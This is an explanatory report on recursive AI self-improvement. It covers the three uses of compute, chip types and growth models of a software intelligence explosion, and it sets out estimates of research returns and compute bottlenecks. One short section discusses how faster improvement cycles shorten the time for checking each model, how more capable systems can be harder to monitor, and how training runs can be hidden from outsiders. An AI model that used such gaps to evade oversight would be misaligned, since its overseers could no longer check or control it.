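# How hardware choice and compute scale affect the safety of self-improving AI systems

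## What a self-improving AI system needs from its hardware

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which are then better at building the next ones. An AI system needs computer chips to run, to test research ideas and to train its successor. Some researchers expect a shortage of chips to keep this process slow enough for people to keep up with, while others expect better software to make up for the shortage. Researchers also disagree about which kind of chip the process needs, because a processor designed for one narrow job can do it much faster than a processor that runs any program, but may be useless once the job changes.

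The idea of self-improving AI dates from 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". This remained theory for decades, but *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 recent papers and concluded that parts of the self-improvement loop are now ordinary engineering. Nearly all of that work is what the survey calls bounded self-refinement, in which a system gets better at meeting a fixed outside standard, such as a set of software tests. Systems that also rewrite the standard are still rare.

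Self-improvement has a narrow and a wide sense. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) uses the narrow sense, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor with no human help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the wide sense, in which AI speeds up the development of future AI. The wide sense is more useful for questions about hardware, because AI systems that work with people on AI development already use chips and change the pace of research. However, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that a loose enough definition would include almost any technology, since people have always used tools to make better tools.

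Such a loop exists in late 2026. Claude wrote more than 90% of the code contributions at Anthropic in September, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), which summarises the company's filing to go public. Claude also takes part in experiments, prepares training data and runs evaluations, while engineers increasingly direct and review. Code volume is a crude measure of research, and success rates on research tasks are more modest. At OpenAI, agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps using tools) completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. Their success rate was 79% at monitoring training runs but 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. People still choose the problems and judge the results, but Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports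 that METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risk, estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as a year ago.

### Three uses of compute

Compute is the amount of calculation available or used. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. They measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). AI laboratories use compute for training, experiments and inference.

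Training compute is used to produce the weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside a model, for a model that people will use. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly to improve the model's output. The largest training run that the research institute Epoch AI had on record in mid-2026 was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Experiment compute is used for trial runs that test research ideas. In a small example from March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a researcher now at Anthropic, had an AI agent look for ways to speed up the training of Nanochat, a chatbot about as capable as OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. The agent found better starting values and increased the amount of text that the model takes into account at once. Within a week, the training time fell from just over two hours to one hour and 39 minutes, according to Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human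 control?*. None of the changes was novel, but Karpathy had missed them.

At full scale, this sort of exploration costs far more than the final training run that follows it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final runs behind released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. For two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, they found 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest covers experiments, generating artificial training data, and models that were never released. Experiments leave chips idle more often than a carefully tuned final run does, so the final run's share of the operations performed is probably somewhat higher than its share of spending.

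Inference compute runs a model that has already finished training, whether to answer a customer's question or to do research as a coding agent. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices. By October, the figure was $2,400. OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's compute, which roughly indicates how much they value inference relative to the team's other uses of its chips.

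The exchange is possible because the same chips can often serve all three purposes. Anthropic runs its compute as a single shared pool. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) estimates that the pool cost $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion for serving paying customers and at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use. Serving more customers can therefore leave less compute for research in the short run, as Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Hindustan Times.

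In a self-improving system, the three uses of compute form a cycle. A model uses inference compute to propose a change to how its developers train models. Trial runs on small models then use experiment compute to test whether the change helps. The developers build successful changes into the next large training run, and the resulting model proposes the next changes. A shortage of compute at any step could slow the whole cycle, even if the other steps have plenty of chips.

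### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Much of what the loop produces gets more out of the same chips. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given capability, so it doubles when that compute halves. Karpathy's agent cut training time by 18%, which is a gain in algorithmic efficiency of about 22% (1 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 1.22) if the machine stayed the same.

Over longer periods, the gains are very large but hard to measure precisely. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a 700-fold improvement between 2019 and 2026 in reaching GPT-2's level on one standard measure, its error in predicting text, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. The Nanochat figures suggest a smaller gain. OpenAI trained GPT-2 for 168 hours on 32 chips, or 5,376 chip-hours, while the agent's best version needs about 13 chip-hours on an eight-chip machine. Part of this roughly 400-fold reduction must come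 from faster chips. The two comparisons use different tests for matching GPT-2, and any estimate of algorithmic progress depends on such a choice.

Effective compute combines the hardware and the software in one number: physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, explained it to investors in a video that the programmer Simon Willison transcribed in Willison (2026). In Brown's example a laboratory has 100 units of physical compute and finds a fourfold improvement:

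Before: 100 units × 1 = 100 units of effective compute.
After: 100 units × 4 = 400 units of effective compute.

After a fourfold gain in training efficiency, a laboratory with 100 units of compute can train its old model with 25 units, or use all 100 to train a model that would previously have needed 400. Brown added that successive gains multiply.

That is a simplification, because a method may help a small model more than a large one, or the reverse. Something similar happened when Anthropic had a team of Claude agents work on an AI safety problem, how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. For about $18,000 of compute, the agents closed 97% of a performance gap, compared with 23% for two human researchers, but the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. Checking whether the results of small experiments hold at full size takes much more compute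 than the experiments themselves, which is one reason efficient software doesn't remove the need for chips.

### From general-purpose to specialised chips

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication. The chip multiplies long rows of numbers in pairs and adds up the products, billions of times, in a pattern that the programmer knows in advance. Chips differ in how much of their silicon they devote to matrix multiplication rather than to supporting other kinds of work.

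The central processing unit (CPU) is the main processor in a laptop or server, and the most general type. It has a modest number of powerful cores, and much of each core's circuitry is used to predict the next instruction and keep recent data nearby. Programs that make many decisions need that circuitry, but matrix multiplication hardly uses it, so a CPU is flexible but slow at bulk arithmetic.

A graphics processing unit (GPU) has thousands of simpler arithmetic units, which work in groups, each group applying one instruction to many numbers at once. Engineers designed it to draw images, which requires the same kind of repetitive arithmetic. It is slower on programs whose steps depend on one another or branch in different directions, but researchers can still program it to test an unusual idea within hours. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI GPUs, also includes blocks that only multiply small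 matrices, so its chips are partly general-purpose and partly specialised.

The core of Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) is a large grid of units that multiply and add, each passing numbers directly to its neighbour. This lets the chip fetch a number from memory once and use it many times, which saves time and energy. However, the TPU performs poorly on calculations that do not break down into large, regular matrix multiplications. Amazon's Trainium is a similar accelerator. Engineers often call such chips application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs).

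Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) are hard to place on this scale. An FPGA is a grid of small logic blocks with switches in the wiring between them, which let an engineer change the circuit itself after the chip has left the factory. Programming a CPU or GPU changes only the instructions it runs. The switches take up space and slow the signals down, so a design runs slower on an FPGA than on a chip with the same circuit built in permanently. FPGAs suit jobs that change too often, or need too few chips, to justify designing a new one.

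Fixed-function chips are the most specialized, and can run only one model design or even one particular model. A chip built for one particular model has the weights in its circuitry, so it does not need to fetch them from memory. However, it cannot train a model, because training changes the weights, and its owner has to order new chips to switch to a better model.

Specialisation also adds software costs. Anthropic uses TPUs, Trainium chips and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. Each of the four needs software tailored to it, which Brown described in Willison's transcript as expensive and difficult to build.

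### Why FLOP/s is an incomplete measure

Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) compares such different chips by converting their peak number of 8-bit operations per second into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia GPU. Eight-bit precision is low but good enough for much AI work. One of Google's seventh-generation TPUs counts as about 2.3 H100s. This is a sensible way to add up a mixed fleet, but a poor guide to how fast a given job will run, because a chip reaches its peak only if data arrives fast enough.

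Memory speed often limits how fast an AI system can run. Suppose a model with 70 billion one-byte weights runs on a chip with the H100's specifications. The chip can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second and read 3.35 terabytes per second from memory. The weights and working data would nearly fill its 80 gigabytes. To produce one token (a word or piece of a word) for a single user, the chip must read all 70 billion bytes, which takes 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic, one multiplication and one addition per weight, takes only 0.07 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. Serving hundreds of users together removes most of this waste, because the chip can use each reading of the weights for all of them. But it doesn't speed up a single long chain of reasoning, which is what an AI system produces when it works through a hard research problem.

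Splitting the weights among several chips lets them read in parallel, but the chips then have to exchange results, and the links between them limit the speed. Training has the same problem on a larger scale. Thousands of chips each process a share of the data and must combine their results before the next step can begin, so a slow link leaves processors idle. Denain and Wu allowed for this with the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. It has the same peak FLOP/s but worse memory and links, so they assumed lower utilisation, between 15% and 35% of the peak for most training. A run the size of Grok 4's, on 100,000 chips with the H800's 16-bit peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, would take 167 days at 35% utilisation and 390 days at 15%.

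### Three routes from hardware to safety

Hardware could affect the safety of a self-improving system in three ways. First, it helps set the pace of improvement, and so how long people have to respond. Rodriguez warns that faster cycles leave less time to check each model before it helps build the next. Second, hardware may change how the resulting models behave, if only because more compute tends to make them more capable, and OpenAI acknowledges that more capable systems can be harder to monitor. Third, it affects whether outsiders can see, limit or stop the process. Epoch AI can estimate a laboratory's total compute from its power capacity and spending, but Anthropic judges that a single training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo.

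## Whether AI progress can accelerate on a fixed stock of chips

If an AI laboratory stopped buying chips and handed all its research to AI systems, better software would let the same chips do more research, and more research would produce better software. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each new one would take more work than the last. If the feedback between software and research outweighs this rising difficulty, progress speeds up with no new hardware, which is known as a software intelligence explosion. If the rising difficulty is stronger, progress slows down, though it may still be fast for a while.

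### The condition for acceleration

Most attempts to compare the two effects start from a model of economic growth that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how recent work applies it to AI. The central equation is:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is the rate at which it improves, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

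The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much research speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. It is usually lower, because people working in parallel duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. At λ = 0.5, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.4 times as fast.

The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ × L^λ × A^(−β), which falls as A rises. If β is 0.4 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by about a quarter. Ideas seem to get harder to find in human research too. Cunningham and colleagues note that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep growing steadily.

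AI changes the equation because software can increase the supply of researchers. If AI does all the research, the amount of labour depends on how many copies of the AI the chips can run. Twice the chips (C) can run twice as many copies, and so can the same chips with software that is twice as efficient. So L = C × A, and the equation becomes:

dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

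Dividing by A again gives the growth rate:

growth rate = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as efficiency rises, even though C is fixed. If they are equal, efficiency grows exponentially. If λ is smaller, each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the one before.

Papers often express this condition with a number called r, but they define it differently. Ord's r is the exponent on A, which is 1 + λ − β. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, defines r as the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles, which in this model is λ/β. Both equal 1 at the tipping point, but with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, Ord's r is 1.25 and Eth and Davidson's is 2. Most published estimates are of λ/β.

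When λ exceeds β, the equation predicts that A will become infinite at a finite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. Something the equation leaves out must limit growth before then, such as a physical limit or the time needed to build each new system. The equation also assumes that AI researchers become more numerous but not smarter. Ord therefore treats it as something like a lower bound on what the loop could do.

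### What more chips would change

The stock of chips appears in the growth rate only as C^λ. A larger stock speeds up progress at every level of efficiency, but it doesn't affect whether λ is greater than β. With λ = 0.5, ten times as many chips make progress about 3.2 times as fast (10^0.5 ≈ 3.16).

This can still make a large practical difference. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months on the original chips. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, which is about 7% less time if β is 0.4 and 7% more if β is 0.6. The table gives the time for ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement.

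| | Original chips | Ten times the chips |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.4 (progress accelerates) | 45 months | 14 months |
| β = 0.6 (progress slows) | 84 months | 26 months |

The slowing loop with ten times the chips reaches a thousandfold improvement well before the accelerating loop with the original chips. Even if β were only 0.1 (r = 5), the accelerating loop would take 23 months. It always overtakes the slowing loop eventually, but for people trying to keep up with a thousandfold improvement, the number of chips may matter more than the sign of λ − β.

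If λ is smaller than β, progress gradually dies away on a fixed stock of chips, but steady growth in C can offset the growing difficulty of research and keep efficiency rising exponentially. In this model, freezing the number of chips would therefore do most to stop self-improvement that cannot sustain itself without more chips. The model includes only the chips that run AI researchers, not the chips those researchers need for experiments.

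### Estimates of r

Eth and Davidson illustrate r with imaginary AI researchers that each write one paper a month. At first the chips can run only one researcher, which takes two months to write the two papers needed to double its efficiency. The chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers, it takes three months, and if the one after that needs 18 papers from four researchers, it takes four and a half. Progress is slowing, and r is about 0.6. If the later doublings instead need only 3 and 4.5 papers, they take 1.5 months and about 1.1 months. In this case r is about 1.7, and the toy model reaches infinity after eight months. The tipping point between the two cases is where each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the last.

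Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the work by comparing growth in efficiency with growth in human research. The best data Eth and Davidson found were Epoch AI's figures for image recognition, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times (range 0.8 to 2.4) for each doubling of research input. Epoch AI's central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation) and 3.5 for programs that solve a common type of logic problem.

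These figures leave out new capabilities and most improvements that developers make after the main training run. Eth and Davidson allowed for both and reached a best guess between 1 and 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because past progress happened while computing power was growing quickly. That growth allowed more experiments, and each new scale of hardware may have made some new discoveries easy. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would get neither benefit.

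Progress could still be fast with an r below 1. Eth and Davidson calculate that if software is doubling every month when AI takes over the research, an r of 0.7 still gives about a 30-fold improvement in a little under a year. With an r of 3, the doublings after the first month would take 19 days, then 12, then less than eight.

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden tried to narrow the estimate down. They started from the 1.4 for image recognition and adjusted it step by step:

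- They doubled it to 2.8, because more efficient training can also produce a more capable model, and a more capable researcher may be worth several weaker ones.
- They raised it to 4 for improvements after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better prompts.
- They lowered it to 3 because the supply of compute for experiments would stop growing.
- They lowered it to 1.7 because researchers could no longer pick the easy discoveries at each new scale of hardware.
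- They lowered it to 1.2 because software would be closer to its limits by 2030.

They wrote r as λα/β, where α is the weight of research labour as opposed to experiments. Their central values were λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. Their final range for r was 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate at first.

The estimate depends heavily on the doubling for capability. Davidson and Houlden based the doubling on small machine learning experiments, which suggested a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5. Without it, the estimate would be 0.6, and progress would slow from the start.

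To turn r into a forecast, they imagined AI that could replace each human researcher with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They guessed that this would immediately make software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. They also assumed that software could improve by a factor of between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ before reaching its limits. Their simulations gave roughly a 60% chance of at least three years of AI progress in one year, and a 20% chance of at least ten. A year of progress here means a tenfold increase in effective compute, about the recent annual rate from hardware and software together. Three years' progress would therefore be a thousandfold gain from software alone.

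Davidson and Houlden call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact numbers. The forecast of three years of progress in one depends heavily on the initial jump in speed, which could be large even if progress slowed afterwards.

### How strong the loop is now

Setting L equal to C × A assumes that doubling efficiency doubles the amount of research. That is reasonable if AI does all the work, but people still do a large part of it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore tried to measure how much better AI actually adds to research. They looked for a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as chips or human researchers. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

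return to research × extra research per point of capability × points of capability per unit of efficiency growth > 1

The return to research is the same as λ/β. They set it at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been growing about threefold a year. For capability they used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks. Models gain about 6.5 points on it whenever effective compute grows by a factor of 2.72, which is one unit of growth on a natural logarithmic scale. The condition then becomes:

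1 × extra research per point × 6.5 > 1

So the loop sustains itself if each point raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. In other words, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points, which must double the amount of effective research to produce the next doubling.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that fourfold gain is an observed increase of about 9% per point (ln 4 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.087). Multiplying this by 6.5 gives a loop strength of 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires.

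Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would make the loop even weaker, but they expect the gain per point to rise as models improve. A twelvefold gain over the same 16 points would have been just enough to reach the threshold. Anthropic employees reported about a twelvefold gain in October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. They were using a newer and more capable model, however, so the gain per point is smaller than that figure suggests. METR, which collected the answers through informal polls, considered them very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

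The threshold is also uncertain. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list but do not use has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year. With the same growth in research inputs, that would lower the threshold to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough. But research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

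### Why automating more tasks is not enough

The simple model also treats many weak researchers as equal to fewer strong ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) objects that no number of first-year computer science students could replace an outstanding AI researcher. Tadepalli's model divides research into many tasks, all of which are necessary. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work a given amount of inference compute produces on the tasks that AI can do.

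Suppose a laboratory has ten human researchers and enough chips to do the work of 100 more, but AI can do only half the tasks. Tadepalli's formula, with his central value for how easily one task can make up for another (an elasticity of substitution of 0.61), gives the laboratory the output of about 43 researchers. More efficient AI would raise that output, but even unlimited efficiency could not raise it above that of 59 researchers, because people would still have to do the other half of the tasks.

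Now suppose that AI learns to do more tasks but does not become more efficient. The chips have to cover a wider range of work, so each task gets less compute. At first this still raises output, because the ten people can concentrate on fewer tasks. Once AI can do about 91% of the tasks, output reaches that of 110 researchers, which is the combined labor of the people and the AI. Automating the remaining 9% would add nothing, since the same chips can still only do the work of 100 researchers. Only more chips or more efficient software could raise output further.

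An explosion therefore needs both kinds of progress, and the slower one limits its speed. Tadepalli estimated a return for each, with 1 as the threshold. For efficiency, he relied mainly on the fall in inference compute needed to reach a fixed score on a science test, combined with estimates from training. Dividing the growth in efficiency by the growth in laboratory staff gave a return of 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52.

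He measured capability using METR's estimates of how long a task, in human working time, AI can complete with a 50% success rate. That length has recently doubled about every 131 days, and he attributed 46% of the growth to software. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, he calculated that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. This gave a return of 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

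Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. He is more confident that efficiency is the weaker side, which was true in 80% of the simulations. If he is right, a laboratory could announce that AI can do nearly all of its research tasks and still lack the chips or efficiency to make progress accelerate. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the result, more than all the other inputs combined.

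The estimates by Eth and Davidson, Davidson and Houlden, and Tadepalli are all close to the threshold or span it. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because both Forethought papers start from the same image recognition data and all three estimates use the number of researchers or staff as a rough measure of research effort. None comes from a laboratory that held its stock of chips fixed.

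### The sceptics and the latest evidence

Some sceptics accept that AI speeds up research but expect losses at each step to keep the loop from sustaining itself. Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, argued on the economics blog Noahpinion in September 2026 that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to do so. That gap is much larger than the one Cunningham and colleagues found.

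Naam argues, in part, that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest. In OpenAI's internal data for the first seven months of 2026, models reached 80% success without help only on tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes. A rule of thumb based on benchmark scores would have predicted about four hours for one of the company's recent models. Naam acknowledges that the internal tasks differed from the benchmark tasks. OpenAI's agents have also improved since then. By October they completed nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, although that is a lower standard than 80% success.

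He also points out that token use per researcher at OpenAI grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. That is about 7% more experiments for each doubling of tokens. But the number of experiments is a poor measure of what the extra tokens achieved, because some tokens may have gone into designing better experiments, and a limited supply of chips could have kept the number down.

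Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, from October, examines the value of running many agents in parallel, which λ measures. If output grows as the 0.5 power of the number of agents, doubling output takes four times as many agents. At a power of 0.1, it takes 1,024 times as many. Naam finds that the clearest experiments with larger teams show even weaker gains on hard problems, sometimes levelling off completely. If so, extra chips would also do little. At λ = 0.1, ten times the chips would raise the pace by only about 26%.

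This is probably too pessimistic. Naam agrees that many agents can solve a lot of problems faster, and AI research includes many separate jobs, such as testing different training settings, that agents can divide among themselves. About 10,000 agents working together for 88 hours produced OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, though fewer might have been enough. More importantly, a laboratory can use efficiency gains to train a smarter model instead of running more copies, which is why Davidson and Houlden doubled their estimate of r to account for capability.

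In *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert (2026) doubts that a smarter model will be enough to start a runaway loop of self-improvement. He says such a loop requires that models can keep improving their successors, that each improvement leads to a bigger one, and that friction does not build up along the way. He expects friction to prevent the loop. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test, but building a leading model means getting many ideas to work together without making something else worse. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in getting the last 1–3% of performance.

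Lambert expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight. How pessimistic this is depends on how progress is measured. Linear growth in algorithmic efficiency would require β = 1 + λ. If λ is 0.5, that makes r 0.33, which is below the low end of Davidson and Houlden's range. But a model gains a roughly fixed number of ECI points each time effective compute doubles, so linear progress on that index would mean exponential growth in efficiency.

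METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, based partly on the scores of unreleased models. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast as previously (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), The Indian Express reported. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It also saw no major bottleneck in the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in this.

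*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's report, takes the finding as a sign that strong diminishing returns have not set in, and suggests that full self-improvement could be less than a year away. This is hard to reconcile with Lambert's forecast, but some of his doubts still apply. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, and METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, as Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. Outsiders cannot easily settle the question, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful.

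The finding also doesn't test whether progress can accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. According to *Iron Makes Iron*, some critics pointed out that Anthropic's spending on compute seems to have grown even faster than its models' capabilities. A feedback loop can also double the pace of progress without being self-sustaining. Suppose the loop has a strength of 0.5, close to the 0.56 implied by Cunningham and colleagues' figures. Every 1% gain in efficiency from outside inputs then leads to another 0.5% through better AI research, which leads to another 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%. Progress would eventually be twice as fast as before for as long as the supply of chips and researchers kept growing, but it would fade if that growth stopped.

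## Whether a shortage of compute would halt the acceleration

A laboratory needs chips both to run AI researchers and to test their ideas. The simplest growth models include only the AI researchers, so in those models better software can always make up for a lack of hardware. In practice, a million AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calls this the best objection to a software intelligence explosion, although he does not find it convincing.

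### The bottleneck argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI research depends on experiments, because nobody can tell by reasoning alone which ideas will work.
2. Experiments need compute.
3. Better thinking can save some of this compute, but only up to a point.
4. On a fixed stock of chips, research therefore has a maximum speed, however many AI researchers there are and however clever they may be.

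A maximum speed could still be very high. The sceptic's case that progress would slow down also relies on ideas getting harder to find. Once the AI researchers are using every experiment as well as possible, each new discovery needs more experiments than the last, and the chips can't run them any faster.

Few people dispute the first two premises, but the third is harder to judge. A good researcher can save compute by testing an idea on a small model, stopping a failing run early, or recognizing that an experiment isn't worth running. But results from small models don't always carry over to large ones.

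The AI researchers also use chips. Suppose half of a laboratory's chips run AI researchers and half run experiments. If the researchers become far more efficient, the laboratory can move nearly all of the first half to experiments, but this at most doubles its experiment compute, and it can only do so once.

### How high the ceiling would be

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and laboratories respond by using 2% more compute per researcher, σ is 2. When σ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but when it is below 1, the scarcer input limits the whole process.

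The usual formula for this is the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here K is the compute available for research, L is research labour, Y is the pace of software progress, and α is the weight of compute. The exponent ρ (rho) equals 1 − 1/σ, so it is negative when σ is below 1. Setting K and L to 1 at the start makes Y start at 1 too.

Suppose compute stays at 1 while AI labour grows without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, and the formula reduces to α^(1/ρ). With equal weights (α = 0.5), the ceiling is:

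ρ = −0.4: 0.5^(−2.5) ≈ 5.7 times the starting pace
ρ = −0.2: 0.5^(−5) = 32 times the starting pace

Epoch AI based its argument for a low ceiling on a 2014 study of American manufacturing, which estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7, equivalent to a ρ of about −0.4. According to Forethought, economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, and these imply ceilings between about 2 and 100.

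The table shows how the pace would approach the ceiling as labour grows and compute stays fixed.

| Increase in labour | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 million times | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | no ceiling |

The weights matter as much as the exponent. With ρ at −0.4, reducing the weight on compute from 0.5 to 0.3 raises the ceiling from 5.7 to about 20, while increasing the weight to 0.7 lowers the ceiling to 2.4. Nobody has measured the weights for AI research with any confidence.

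Even a low ceiling would allow a lot of progress before research slowed to its original pace. Suppose the ceiling is 5.7, the lower value, and human researchers would take six months to double algorithmic efficiency the first time. If β, which describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, is 0.25 (Davidson and Houlden's central value), ten doublings would take a constant human workforce about 12 years and unlimited AI labour 26 months. Efficiency would then be about a thousand times higher. The growing difficulty of research would have brought the pace back to one doubling every six months, so the bottleneck would prevent a runaway process in this example.

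Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combined the CES formula with the model of research in which ideas get harder to find. They worked out when efficiency would grow explosively if AI could do all the research and the stock of chips stayed the same. The condition depends on σ, and on λ, which measures how well research divides among parallel workers:

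| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | λ > β |
| σ equal to 1 | λ × weight of labour > β |
| σ below 1 | β < 0 |

The last condition requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have produced an explosion. Davidson and Houlden's central values, a λ of 0.6 and a labour weight of 0.5, easily meet the condition for σ above 1 (0.6 against 0.25) and narrowly meet the condition for σ equal to 1 (0.3 against 0.25). If σ is even slightly below 1, these values fail the last condition, although the acceleration might halt only after a very large improvement in software.

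### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu then tried to estimate σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period, so the companies' response should show how easily compute and researchers can replace each other. The data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and exclude AI's own contribution to research, which was small before 2025.

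The first version of the model uses total research compute as the compute input and estimates the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, labour and compute replace each other easily, and limited compute puts no ceiling on progress.

The second version replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, which are close in size to the company's largest training runs. Whitfill and Wu calculate this number by dividing research compute by training compute. If small experiments reliably predict the results of large ones, the number of useful experiments the company can run is multiplied by a constant factor. The estimated σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, more labour would not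 speed up research unless the company could also run more near-frontier experiments.

The two versions disagree because operations became much cheaper relative to pay, while near-frontier experiments became more expensive relative to pay because training runs grew so quickly. The companies used far more operations per employee, as they would if compute could replace labour. But they also spent a growing share of their money on near-frontier experiments despite the rising cost, as they would if labour could not replace those experiments.

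More efficient algorithms don't help in the second version. A gain that reduces the compute needed for each experiment also lets the company train a more capable model with the same chips, and the experiments then have to keep pace with that model. The disagreement is therefore about whether researchers can learn what they need from experiments much smaller than the final model.

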